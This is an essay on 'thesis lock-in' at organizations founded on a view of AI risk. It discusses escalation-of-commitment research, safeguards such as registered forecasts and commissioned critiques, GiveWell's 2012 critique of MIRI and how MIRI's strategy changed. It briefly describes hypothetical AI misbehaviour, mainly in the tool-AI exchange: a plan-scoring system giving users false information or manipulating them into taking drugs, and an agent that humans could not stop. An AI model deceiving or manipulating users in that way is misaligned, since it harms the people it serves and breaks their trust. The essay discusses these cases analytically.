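# Safeguards against thesis lock-in at organizations founded on a view of AI risk

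## What thesis lock-in is and how to tell whether a safeguard worked

Thesis lock-in occurs when an organization keeps its founding claim regardless of the evidence, because its money, staff and reputation depend on that claim. Any organization with a cause can fall into it. In the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), people have founded organizations on opposite views of how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe, a question nobody can yet settle.

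A risk-premised organization is one whose mission or fundraising assumes a particular level of AI risk, high or low. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, is an example on the high side. In *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon (2023), called human extinction the most likely outcome of building smarter-than-human AI before anyone knows how to direct its aims. An example on the low side is AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter and research project run by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. It is built on the view that AI will change the world at roughly the pace of electricity or the internet, and that ordinary institutions can keep control of it. A trade association that raised money from AI developers by telling legislators that catastrophe is far-fetched would be a purer low-risk case, since its income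 would depend on the claim.

If researchers at a high-risk group concluded that the danger was slight, they would in effect be telling their donors to give elsewhere. The trade association would have the same problem if its researchers concluded that the danger was serious. People who worry about this have proposed or tried five safeguards to keep such an organization able to change its stance, meaning the risk estimate, strategy and founding thesis it publicly holds and acts on. The safeguards are public statements of what would change its mind, forecasts registered in advance, internal red teams, commissioned critiques and sunset clauses. It is hard to tell whether any of them works, partly because lock-in is hard to see from outside.

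### Lock-in and justified confidence

An organization that has said the same thing for twenty years may be locked in, but it may also be right. Geologists have held to plate tectonics for half a century, and nobody considers them locked in. Whether an organization is locked in depends on what it would have done if the evidence had gone the other way.

By the rules of probability, nobody can coherently expect an experiment to strengthen their view on balance. Suppose a group puts 40% on its founding claim, and an upcoming experiment would give an alarming result 80% of the time if the claim were true and 30% of the time if it were false. The chance of an alarming result is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3, or 50%. By Bayes' rule, the formula for how far a result should shift a belief, an alarming result should raise the group's estimate to 0.32/0.50 = 64%, and a reassuring one should lower it to 0.08/0.50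 = 16%. The average of those two figures, weighted by their chances, is 40% again, and it equals the starting estimate whatever the numbers. A group that would go to 64% on the alarming result, but would find fault with the experiment and stay at 40% on the reassuring one, is locked in to that extent, even if its founding claim is true.

Outsiders usually see only one result and the group's reaction to it, not how the group would have reacted to a different result. Much of what happens in AI is also weak evidence for deciding between the two camps. People who think the risk is low expect another year without a catastrophe, but so do most people who think it is high, because they fear systems more capable than today's. A group that keeps its view after such a year has done nothing wrong. Several of the five devices are meant to record how a group would react to each possible result before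 the result comes in.

### How lock-in arises

One cause of thesis lock-in is self-selection, which can happen without any psychological bias. People who think AI will probably kill everyone apply for jobs at organizations that take this seriously, and people who think it is nonsense mostly don't. Donors select themselves in the same way, and departures then strengthen the effect. If five employees put the risk at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 90%, their average is 58%. If the one at 20% resigns, the average rises to 67.5%, though nobody has changed their mind and there is no new evidence.

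Public commitment also makes it harder for those who stay to abandon the thesis. A founder who has testified to a legislature, written a book and recruited friends based on a claim cannot withdraw it quietly. Some people will see the withdrawal as honest, but others will take it as proof that the earlier confidence was unfounded, and opponents will quote it for years.

Escalation of commitment is the tendency to keep investing in a failing course of action because one has already invested in it. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) notes that economists have described similar tendencies as the sunk-cost fallacy and lock-in. The organizational psychologist Barry Staw published the founding experiment in 1976.

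Staw had 240 undergraduates at the University of Illinois make financial decisions for an imaginary company in decline. Some of them chose which of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products, would get $10 million for research and development. To emphasize that the choice was theirs, Staw had them write their names on each page of the case materials. The other students were told that an earlier financial officer had made the choice. Everyone then saw five years of results. In some versions the chosen division had returned to profit while the other kept declining, and in the rest the results were reversed. Finally, each student split another $20 million between the two divisions, and Staw measured commitment by the amount that went to the division chosen earlier.

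Students gave more to the earlier choice when they had made it themselves and when it had done badly, and they gave the most when both were true. Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, put the original effects of responsibility and of bad results at about half a standard deviation each, which is moderate. The additional effect of having personally made a choice that did badly, the finding that made the study famous, was much weaker.

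It has not replicated well. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, ran the scenario in Polish with 365 people and found no effect of responsibility. Participants put more money into whichever project was doing better. However, the Polish team didn't ask the participants who made the first choice to justify it briefly, as Staw had, and justifying a choice may be part of what binds people to it. Dhanda and colleagues stayed closer to the original procedure, with 400 people recruited online. The average amounts given to the division chosen earlier, in millions of dollars out of 20, were as follows.

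| | Chosen division did well | Chosen division did badly |
|---|---|---|
| Participant made the first choice | 11.49 | 8.41 |
| Someone else made the first choice | 9.02 | 6.99 |

Responsibility mattered here, as it had in Staw's experiment. But bad results made people cut the funding, the reverse of what Staw found, and there was no sign that people who had chosen the failing division were especially stubborn about it. On average they gave it 42% of the money. The open-science group FORRT keeps a catalogue of repeat studies, which lists Staw's experiment under the title *Knee-deep in the big muddy* and has one further entry for it, from 2022, with a mixed outcome.

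The surviving finding is milder than the textbook version. People favour what they chose themselves, but they still respond to bad news. If the same holds at an organization founded on a view of AI risk, its founders would lower their estimate of the risk when the evidence turned against it, but would still end up with a higher estimate than a newcomer looking at the same facts. Applying the finding to such organizations is a guess. The volunteers in these experiments handed out imaginary money and had no salaries, friends or donors depending on the answer, so the experiments may well understate how strongly a real founder would favour the original view.

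Staw's account suggests having someone other than the original decider review the decision. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions for the Management*, tested this in a working organization instead of a classroom and found conditional support for it. They found no support for another proposed remedy, reducing the risk that the project fails.

### "When Prophecy Fails"

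The best-known account of a belief surviving its refutation is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and several paid observers joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages through automatic writing. Martin predicted that a great flood would come on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would collect believers beforehand. Neither came. Early that morning, Martin announced a new message that the flood had been called off because the group had spread so much light. According to the book, members who had shunned publicity then telephoned the newspapers, and the committed ones kept their faith. The case helped launch Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, according to which people find it unpleasant to hold conflicting beliefs, and someone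 who has given up a great deal for a belief would rather explain away the refutation than admit the sacrifice was wasted.

*Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) disputes nearly all of this, using Festinger's newly unsealed papers and UFO magazines of the period. The group had recruited energetically before the predicted date. Charles Laughead, a physician and Martin's chief follower, had published the prophecy in a magazine and announced a book of Martin's teachings. The researchers' notes also describe Laughead and others working hard to convert five visiting teenagers. The calls to the press were therefore not a great change. Afterwards the group dissolved. Martin told a magazine in 1955 that she had not really expected a saucer to pick her up, and the twenty-four volumes of her later teachings contain no defence of the prophecy.

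The researchers had also interfered. Members revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". On the night itself, he scoffed at Martin's first attempt at an explanation and left the house. Outside, Laughead, who had just lost a university job for promoting the prophecy, told him, "I've cut every bridge," and "I can't afford to doubt." Martin did not write the message that the book's argument depends on until Riecken came back and declared that all doubt was gone. Laughead's words describe lock-in from the inside very well, but he said them because Riecken had pleaded for reassurance.

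Kelly concedes that belief lasted for some days after the prophecy failed, and found no record that Laughead or his wife Lillian ever formally recanted. Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO and conspiracy beliefs, told The Debrief, in *Alarm Bells Went Off*, that the focus on recruiting was narrow and that the leaders' commitment to UFO belief in general had deepened. Kelly replies that the book made a claim about the prophecy, and that belief in UFOs was common in those circles with or without Martin. They can both be right, because they are talking about different beliefs. The leaders dropped a dated prediction and kept the worldview that had produced it. An organization can likewise admit that a forecast was wrong without reconsidering the claim the forecast was meant to test.

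The episode is therefore poor evidence that groups become more committed to their beliefs when events refute them. In a separate review, Kelly argues that failed prophecies often end religious movements, and that scholars have thought otherwise because surviving groups are easier to find and study. The same bias could make lock-in look more common than it is, because an organization whose staff lose faith in its premise may close, and few people will write about it.

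### Five devices and their loopholes

When an organization says publicly what would change its mind, it commits to a condition before the evidence arrives, and anyone can then check that condition against events. The condition may be a crux, which is a question whose answer would move the organization's estimate on the main issue, or a threshold, which is a level of evidence at which it has said it will change its assessment or conduct. The organization can still avoid reconsidering by choosing a convenient condition. For example, a group that thinks the risk is high can promise to reconsider when science fully understands how AI systems work, which sounds open-minded but may not require it to change anything for decades, while a group that thinks the risk is low can promise to reconsider after a catastrophe. Reconsidering is also easier to avoid if the organization alone decides whether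 the condition has been met.

A registered forecast is a dated, public prediction specific enough for someone to mark it right or wrong later. It protects against hindsight bias, the tendency to remember one's old estimate as closer to the outcome than it was. An organization can easily get around this safeguard by forecasting things that do not bear on its thesis. If an alarming result is 80% likely whether or not the founding claim is true, the estimate in the worked example above should stay at 40% whether or not the result occurs. A group can build a good record on chip sales and test scores, where its opponents would have given the same numbers, without ever registering a prediction on which the two sides differ.

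Internal red teams are staff assigned to argue against their own organization's conclusions or find faults in them. This resembles the remedy that Dunegan and colleagues tested, since the person reviewing the decision did not make it. But the reviewer is only partly independent, because they passed the same hiring filter as everyone else and are paid by the same donors. An organization that wants the appearance of scrutiny without the risk can assign the team secondary matters, such as whether a paper's method is sound, and exclude the founding claim. It can also have the team report privately to the people whose conclusions it attacks.

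A commissioned critique is criticism that an organization requests or pays for from outsiders, through a review or a prize. It can produce arguments that the organization's own staff are unlikely to make, because outsiders can say that the founding claim is false without losing their jobs. But the organization still writes the question, picks the critics or judges, and decides what to do with the answer. If it publishes a severe critique beside a polite reply, changes nothing, and gains a reputation for openness, the critique has made the founding claim easier to keep.

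A sunset clause ends an organization or programme on a set date or event unless someone actively renews it. This shifts the usual burden of argument from those who want to close it to those who want to continue, who must make their case afresh using evidence that has emerged since the founding. The safeguard is weakest at renewal, which becomes a formality if the executives and board members voting on it would lose their positions and nothing obliges them to argue the thesis again. The clause also puts little pressure on an organization if the end date is twenty years away.

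### Judging whether a device worked

Organizations change their stance for many reasons, and some changes are very small. So a claim that a safeguard worked needs evidence of the change's size, direction and cause.

Size has four degrees, here with the example of a high-risk group.

| Degree | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | How the organization describes its claim | "Will" becomes "could" on the website |
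| Estimate | The probability or date it gives | A 30% risk by 2040 becomes 15% |
| Strategy | Where its money and staff go | It ends its research grants and starts lobbying |
| Thesis | The founding claim itself | It announces that AI is not a serious danger |

The degrees run roughly from easy to hard, but an organization need not go through them in order. It may change its strategy without changing its estimate, because a method failed or a grant ran out. It may also halve its estimate and keep spending as before, which raises the question of whether the estimate was guiding its spending.

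The direction of a change is whether it moves an organization towards or away from its founding premise. Raising its risk estimate moves a group towards its premise if it was founded on the view that AI risk is high, and away if it was founded on the view that the risk is low. Moves away are better evidence that a safeguard worked, because lock-in doesn't stop an organization from becoming surer of what it already believes. A group founded on high risk that raises its estimate after every red-team exercise may be following the evidence, but it hasn't shown that the exercise could lower the estimate. Some changes have no direction, such as a switch from research to lobbying without a change in the estimate.

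The hardest part is establishing whether the safeguard caused the change. Timing can rule out some explanations but proves little by itself. The organization's stated reason is better evidence, but leaders have motives for the reasons they give. For example, they may credit a critic rather than the loss of a donor because it looks more gracious. Most of the work is in testing other explanations, such as new evidence that everyone saw, new leadership, or a shift in funding. The best check is to compare the organization with a similar one that received the same news but didn't have the safeguard. Riecken's conduct in Martin's house is a reminder that the people running the exercise may have produced the reaction themselves.

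An unchanged stance does not by itself show that the safeguard failed, because the critics may have had a poor case. It does count against the safeguard when the evidence met a condition the organization had set for changing its position, or when informed people with nothing at stake changed their minds and the organization did not.

The Calder Centre is an invented think tank with ten researchers, founded on the claim that an AI catastrophe is too unlikely to justify new laws. It puts the chance of one by 2040 at 1%. In January, it pays three outside critics to attack that figure. In April, AI systems at several companies cause a run of serious accidents, which every newspaper covers. In June, the Centre raises its estimate to 4% and thanks the critics by name. In September, it moves two researchers to disaster planning.

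In June, after the critique, the Centre raised its estimate from 1% to 4%, three points away from the premise, and gave the critique as its reason. But two similar think tanks that had not commissioned any criticism also began the year at 1%, and they moved to 3% after the accidents. If the Centre would have done the same without the critique, the accidents account for two of the three points and the critics for about one, though a comparison with only two other organizations is weak evidence even for that. In September the Centre changed its strategy, which ranks higher on the scale than a change of estimate, but it still opposes new laws. The critics get no credit for the September change, because in August the Centre had accepted a large grant that it could spend only on disaster planning, and none of its documents from that autumn mentions them.

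## GiveWell's 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute

In May 2012, the charity evaluator GiveWell publicly explained why it would not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute, the nonprofit that became MIRI the following year. People on both sides wrote a great deal about the dispute and the years around it, so readers can check what the criticism changed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the institute in 2000, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* entry. Yudkowsky at first assumed that a mind more intelligent than humans would also be more moral. He later decided this was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to the danger such a mind could pose. By 2012 its thesis was that within 20 to 100 years someone might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do at least the full range of human intellectual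 work. The institute held that such a system would pursue its goals too capably for humans to stop it, and would therefore wipe out humanity unless researchers had first worked out how to make it "Friendly", with goals in harmony with human ones.

GiveWell had mostly assessed charities with measurable results, such as those working on global health. In 2011 it opened a branch, GiveWell Labs, to consider any cause, and its readers kept asking about the institute. That year, GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky interviewed the institute's staff and one of its supporters, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. In the Tallinn transcript, published by GiveWell (2011), Karnofsky asked why a computer able to predict the results of different actions couldn't simply report them instead of acting.

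The full critique was Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), posted on Less Wrong, a forum popular with the institute's supporters. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, had read a draft, and his comment appeared at the top. He wrote that the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or mistaken but never clearly answered in the institute's writing. The institute had not commissioned the critique, but the director's cooperation made it similar to a commissioned one.

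Karnofsky also said what would change his mind. He promised to read up to 50,000 words of replies authorized by the director or the board, and said impressive achievements or endorsements would also count. If he changed his mind, he said, he would probably try to raise money for the institute.

### The argument about tools, and the doubts about Friendly AI

Karnofsky thought the institute had overlooked what he called "tool" AI. A tool works out which action would do best by some measure and shows the user the result. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent makes the same kind of calculation and then carries out the action. Programmers can usually separate the two steps, so Karnofsky expected even very advanced AI to run as a tool by default. A tool would have no goal of its own and therefore no reason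 to trick anyone, and it could help people work out how to build a safe agent. He argued that the institute was promoting the more dangerous design by preparing to build an agent directly.

Yudkowsky replied in June that "just show me the plan" is easy to say in English but hard to program, because a programmer has to specify what makes one plan, or one explanation of it, better than another. A program that scores plans only by their outcomes might give the user false information to get a good plan carried out. One that scores them by the user's happiness might try to persuade the user to take drugs. If the plan were a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, the user might be unable to check it. He argued that designing a safe tool would therefore take much the same expertise as designing a safe agent, and that the institute was trying to gather people who had it.

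Yudkowsky also denied that the institute had been negligent for not discussing tools, since leading AI researchers such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky had not thought them the obvious answer either. Muehlhauser added in July that there were strong incentives to build agents. He wrote that even if the first six teams built only tools, the seventh could build an agent and destroy the world.

Karnofsky's second doubt was whether a theory of Friendly AI could ever be safe to act on. He put the chance of disaster at over 90% if the institute switched on an AGI built to its finished theory, even if a hundred of the world's most able people had checked the theory. By the institute's own account, a small error would be fatal, and nobody could test the theory by experiment first. He quoted a comparison with cryptography, where researchers still find mistakes in proofs of security after decades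 of practice.

Yudkowsky asked how Karnofsky could know in advance what a hundred such people would miss. He argued that human values were complicated, but not infinitely so. Muehlhauser accepted that the theory could only reduce the risk, and said the institute had never claimed more. He thought the objection mattered only if there was a safer alternative, so the argument returned to whether tools were safer.

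Karnofsky also thought the institute's scenario was too specific. He thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant. He argued that less advanced AI might change the world so much before AGI arrived that earlier theory would be useless. He compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet. Muehlhauser answered that the case assumed only that machines would eventually do most tasks, that they would not necessarily do what people wanted, and that research could improve the odds. It didn't depend on a sudden leap to AGI. He added that experts on the problem could judge which research was likely to stay useful.

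This made the institute's claim harder to refute, but Karnofsky pointed out that a broad aim of reducing the risk from AI gives donors less to check than a narrow aim, which lets an organization set targets and be held to them. Donors to an organization with a broad aim therefore need better evidence that its people are exceptional, and he had not found that evidence in the replies.

### Doubts about competence

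Karnofsky listed signs that the institute was a weak organization. It had few endorsements from impressive people, had passed up chances to test itself, and seemed to spend most of its time on things other than AI or safety theory. In 2009 it lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget of $541,080. Two of his other complaints describe lock-in. He thought the institute put too much weight on shared preconceptions when hiring staff and deciding whose feedback to take seriously. He also thought that when people rejected its arguments, it tended to blame their inferior rationality instead of re-examining the arguments.

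Muehlhauser conceded much of this, writing that the institute had not tried very hard to get endorsements and that its leaders had often been irrational about running an organization. He defended the conferences and popular writing as necessary groundwork for a serious research team, which would need a few million dollars a year and people capable of joining it. The institute had won court judgments for much of the stolen money, and three or four people now checked its accounts.

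In the comments under the critique, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky disagreed about why reform had taken so long. Yudkowsky attributed the reforms to the institute's larger budget. Muehlhauser replied that a donor database, a strategic plan and proper bookkeeping were all covered in *Nonprofits for Dummies*, and that a lack of money had not prevented many of them. When he became director and phoned the institute's advisers, most told him that nobody at the institute had ever asked for their advice.

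### What the institute changed

Much of what Karnofsky wanted from the management was already under way when he published.

| Change | Date | Begun before the critique? |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic plan | August 2011 | Yes |
| New executive director | November 2011 | Yes |
| Monthly progress reports, donor database, staff work logs, tighter control of bank accounts | September 2011 to May 2012 | Yes |
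| Increase in peer-reviewed papers | 2012 | Yes |
| Separate organization for rationality training | Planned in August 2011, running by mid-2012 | Yes |
| Detailed public reply on tool AI | June 2012 | No |
| Sale of its annual conference, the Singularity Summit | December 2012 | No |
| New name | January 2013 | No |
| Less outreach, more mathematical research | Early 2013 | Not adopted, but the director had wanted it since November 2011 |

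Nine months before the critique, MIRI presented its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Strategic Plan 2011* as part of an effort to be more transparent. In May 2012, Muehlhauser had already promised that 2012 would bring more peer-reviewed papers than all previous years combined. MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* reported that it had, except that the publication of some papers had been delayed until 2013.

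The dates don't entirely rule out Karnofsky as a cause of the reforms, because he had raised the endorsements and the lack of tests with the institute's staff in 2011. A simpler explanation is that Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, later the director of development, arrived as interns in April 2011, found the institute in bad shape and were soon running much of it. Muehlhauser had a motive to present the reforms as his own idea, but the published plan supports his account.

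The move to mathematics is harder to attribute to Karnofsky's critique. Muehlhauser wrote in *Revisiting SI's 2011 strategic plan* (2012) that he had been fighting for a shift to research since he became director, and that supporters were anxious to see it. MIRI (2013) reported that it decided on the change after dozens of hours of planning and with input from more than twenty outside advisers. That October, in Open Philanthropy's *10-27-2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, Muehlhauser told Karnofsky that nobody else would make the technical progress and that some insights about strategy would come only from trying. Karnofsky's complaint that the institute spent its time on other things may have strengthened the case for the change. But the change was hardly a concession to him, since it took the institute further into Friendly AI theory, which he had called probably irrelevant and possibly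 harmful. By its own count in MIRI's *2013 in Review*, the institute produced about as much public research of that kind in 2013 as in all past years combined.

The institute changed its name mainly because of a sale agreement, not the critique. Singularity University had bought the conference, and the agreement required a new name so that people would not confuse the two organizations (MIRI, 2013). MIRI said in the same announcement that its mission was unchanged.

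The critique also did not clearly drive supporters away. Fundraising was hard in mid-2012, partly, Muehlhauser thought, because reform did not excite donors. That winter MIRI met its $115,000 goal and raised $230,000 in total. Nobody knows how much it would have raised without Karnofsky's advice to withhold money.

On the scale of wording, estimate, strategy and thesis, the institute changed its strategy but kept its thesis. Most of the change in strategy had causes other than the critique. The critique's clearest effect was to make the institute set out its argument about tool AI.

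### How the critic changed his mind

Karnofsky's view changed more than the institute's. In 2012 he thought that few people with relevant expertise endorsed the institute's arguments. He took this as a sign that experts had good counterarguments they weren't bothering to state, and his view depended on whether they did. He guessed that the tool argument was one of these counterarguments.

In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), Karnofsky wrote that after moving to San Francisco in 2013 he met more people who worked on machine learning. They told him that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the risks, often without any concrete reason for dismissing them. By June 2014 he was writing that this neglect was probably unjustified. Then the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which made much the same case as the institute, but more carefully. Karnofsky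 said he would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan the book, but it won a good deal of praise. The prominent AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed that there was a real problem, and Karnofsky saw no researcher make the argument about tools. Reports from a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico in early 2015 persuaded him that the hidden counterarguments did not exist.

Progress in machine learning also weakened his case directly. He now thought that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, might make an agent much easier to build than a tool. Modern systems were also far harder to inspect than he had expected.

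He was persuaded mainly by how third parties reacted to a book that the institute had not written. He counted the institute's better management as a further reason. His account includes little about the authorized replies he had promised to read.

Karnofsky's account has weaknesses as evidence. He reported the prediction about the book two years after the event, so it was not a registered forecast. He also had something to justify, because his organization was about to fund work he had once opposed. He acknowledged that his social circle had played a part, though he thought it was relatively minor. One of his housemates was Nick Beckstead, formerly of Bostrom's institute at Oxford, who went on to lead the investigation for Karnofsky's first grant to MIRI. However, the note from June 2014 shows that his view was already shifting before the book could have had much effect.

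In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), Karnofsky said he had gone from a sceptic of funding work on AI risk to an advocate. He could change his mind more easily than Yudkowsky could have, because GiveWell's staff, donors and reputation had never depended on the institute being wrong. The institute kept its thesis despite his criticism, which looks less like lock-in given that he later decided much of that criticism was mistaken. He later joined the AI company Anthropic. More recently, in an interview with Rob Wiblin, he gave roughly even odds of things going well if people remain reckless.

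### The 2016 reviews of MIRI's papers

By 2016 Karnofsky was running the Open Philanthropy Project, which had grown out of GiveWell Labs and had already contributed $1,186,000 to a 2015 programme of research grants on AI safety. He now accepted much of MIRI's concern, but that did not settle whether MIRI's research helped to address it.

Open Philanthropy (2016) asked MIRI for its best recent work and received four papers and one unpublished result. Most of these were about how a computer should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that it can't feasibly prove. Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers reviewed each paper, and seven computer science professors and a graduate student acted as outside reviewers. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research plan.

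The reviewers mostly found the work difficult but unimpressive, though one paper was a clear exception. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what a bright graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. Its advisers generally doubted that solving the problems MIRI worked on would be crucial to making AI safe. They thought the work especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within twenty years through deep learning, the method behind most of the recent progress.

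MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had time for much more discussion, whether or not it had made real progress. That may have been a fair description of an unusual field with few qualified judges. But if the prediction was right, bad reviews were hardly evidence of a lack of progress, so by its own reasoning MIRI had agreed to a test it couldn't really fail.

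MIRI (2016) responded that the criticisms were generally reasonable, but it remained more confident than the reviewers. It cited the unpublished result, "logical induction", as a sign that the earlier papers had been steps in the right direction. Some of its staff had already begun a second research plan closer to mainstream machine learning, which MIRI had announced in May, before the funder published its verdict. MIRI's larger change of strategy came after 2020, too late to attribute to these reviewers.

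The reviews led Open Philanthropy to give MIRI less money. It had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, but gave $500,000 for one year, citing its doubts about the research as the main reason. It gave that much partly because it distrusted its own assessment, and partly because MIRI had drawn attention to the problem of AI's goals when few others were writing about it.

A year later, Open Philanthropy (2017) granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of its budget. At $1.25 million a year, this was more than double the previous annual grant. A very positive review of logical induction, which MIRI had said was its best result, helped bring about the increase. The reviewer was a machine learning researcher whom others in the field regarded as outstanding. Open Philanthropy also worried less that a large grant would look like an endorsement, because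 it had by then made several others in the field. The original disagreement remained, as most of its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical of the research.

### Whether a funder's criticism carries more weight

The institute needed donations, so it could not ignore Karnofsky, whose opinion mattered to donors. According to *A brief summary of recent happenings*, it had roughly $500,000 in the bank at the end of 2011 and an annual payroll of about $350,000. In 2016, MIRI's senior staff put several times as much work into Open Philanthropy's review as charities usually put into GiveWell's, and Open Philanthropy counted that time as one reason for the grant.

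It's harder to say that the money made the difference. Karnofsky's critique was also careful and friendly, and both men thanked him for it. A fair comparison would need an equally good critic with no influence over donors, and there isn't an obvious one. In 2012 the institute's existing supporters were already pressing for more research, and it moved in that direction. In 2016 it had more than a year's spending in reserve and could afford to disagree with a possible funder.

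The prospect of funding seems to have drawn attention and detailed answers, and perhaps put some pressure on strategy. It put no pressure on the thesis in 2016, because the funder, Open Philanthropy, largely shared it by then. The reviewers had to judge whether MIRI's mathematics was good and would help with the danger, not whether the danger was real. From 2017, Open Philanthropy was due to provide about half of MIRI's budget, and it now also had a stake in whether the danger was real. In 2023 it ran a contest for essays that might change its mind about AI.

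## Public statements of what would change a mind: MIRI, PauseAI and "AI as Normal Technology"

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky told the Singularity Institute what would change his mind about it. An organization has a harder time saying what would change its mind about its own founding claim, and attempts on both sides of the AI debate have mostly been vaguer than Karnofsky's.

To be useful, a statement of this kind should name an event that believers and sceptics could agree had happened. It needs a date, because without one an organization can always say that the event hasn't happened yet. It should also name a consequence, such as a new estimate or the end of a programme. Otherwise the organization can agree that the event happened and carry on as before. The event must also have a real chance of happening before the harm does, or the organization will learn the answer too late to use it.

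A high-risk group could meet all four requirements by writing: "If, by the end of 2028, outside researchers can reliably find goals that someone has secretly trained into a leading AI model, we will lower our estimate from 60% to 40%." A low-risk group could write: "If output per worker in the United States grows by more than 5% in any year before 2030, we will stop telling legislators that AI spreads slowly." Anyone could later check whether these conditions were met, and ignoring the result would embarrass the group.

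### What MIRI has said would lower its estimate

MIRI has often said that it is willing to change. In a strategy update, MIRI (2024) wrote that if one of its stereotypical beliefs or strategies turned out to be wrong, it should "just ditch the failed belief/strategy and move on", but this statement does not specify any event that would show one to be wrong.

It was more specific about why it was pessimistic. The main reason was that nobody knew how to align AI smarter than humans, meaning how to make its goals compatible with human survival, and researchers had made little progress relative to what the problem required. Alignment is therefore the obvious crux. A member of MIRI's staff more or less confirmed this in the comments under the update, writing that without the premise that nobody would solve alignment in time, they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention".

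This would be hard to use as a test, because MIRI has not said how an outsider could recognize a solution. It thought most work in the field was irrelevant to the central difficulties or assumed them away, so a result that impressed other researchers might not impress MIRI. Its leaders also don't expect a solution. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, think humans should not attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence. They would rather people enhanced human intelligence first and left the problem to the enhanced humans. In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way out through hard work alone. He hoped for a miracle that would violate "some aspect of my background model", but did not say which aspect.

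Some readers who shared much of MIRI's concern thought this was too confident. One pointed out that perhaps only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, and that physicists had spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein developed a theory that didn't need it. Wei Dai, who had argued with MIRI since at least 2011, thought it had been overconfident then that it could solve alignment quickly and was probably overconfident now that the problem was too hard. Dai put the chance of disaster from failed alignment at about 50%, which he considered more than enough to justify a pause.

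In autumn 2023, MIRI polled most of its researchers on when AGI would arrive and published the results. The median answer was nine years. MIRI could have promised to reconsider its view if 2033 came without AGI, but it attached no consequence to the poll.

### How MIRI changed its strategy

In 2017 MIRI started a new research programme that involved much more engineering than its earlier mathematical work. In December 2020 Soares announced that the programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI spent the next two years looking for better plans, supporting smaller research projects and writing up its views.

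In 2023 MIRI made policy its first priority and public communication its second. It wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. Until recently it had put much more hope in research, because it thought such an agreement would be so difficult to reach. MIRI said it changed its mind because it had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because the public had taken the danger more seriously than it expected. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* that March, which called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, was the magazine's most visited page for a week. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. At a Senate forum, Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened by asking the guests for their probability of doom. MIRI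 said it would not have predicted that at the start of the year.

MIRI had not named any of these events beforehand as a reason to change course. In 2020 its test was whether two people still had enough hope, which nobody else could check. Still, the decision counts in MIRI's favour, because the experiments on escalation of commitment suggest that people favour projects they chose themselves, and MIRI's leaders publicly gave up on one of theirs. MIRI also published a dissent from Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, who thought that research was MIRI's greater advantage in the longer run and that it should do more experimental work.

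This large change of strategy left MIRI's thesis unchanged. The failure of research made MIRI more pessimistic, while the public response made the situation look "a little less bleak" than a year earlier. The more hopeful outlook was a small move away from its premise, but it reflected a revised view of whether governments might act. MIRI was still as sure as before that unaligned AI would be deadly.

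MIRI also said that GPT-4, the OpenAI model released in March 2023, had made some of its staff more pessimistic because it was more capable than they expected. But GPT-4 was well behaved most of the time, and critics asked why that had not made MIRI more optimistic.

### Matthew Barnett's argument about GPT-4

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who later co-founded the AI company Mechanize, made the most careful version of this complaint in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). His evidence came from MIRI's older writing. In one of Yudkowsky's essays, someone wishes for their mother to be farther from a burning building, and the wish comes true in a way that hurts her because the wisher never mentioned her safety. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room, and he called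 it "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go.

Barnett distinguished two problems: giving a computer a way to judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would, and making a powerful AI care about those judgments. He argued that MIRI had considered both problems hard, and that GPT-4 had gone a long way towards solving the first. A user could ask it whether an outcome was good and usually get a sensible answer, and it generally did what people meant instead of following their words literally. He concluded that MIRI should probably consider alignment somewhat easier than it had before.

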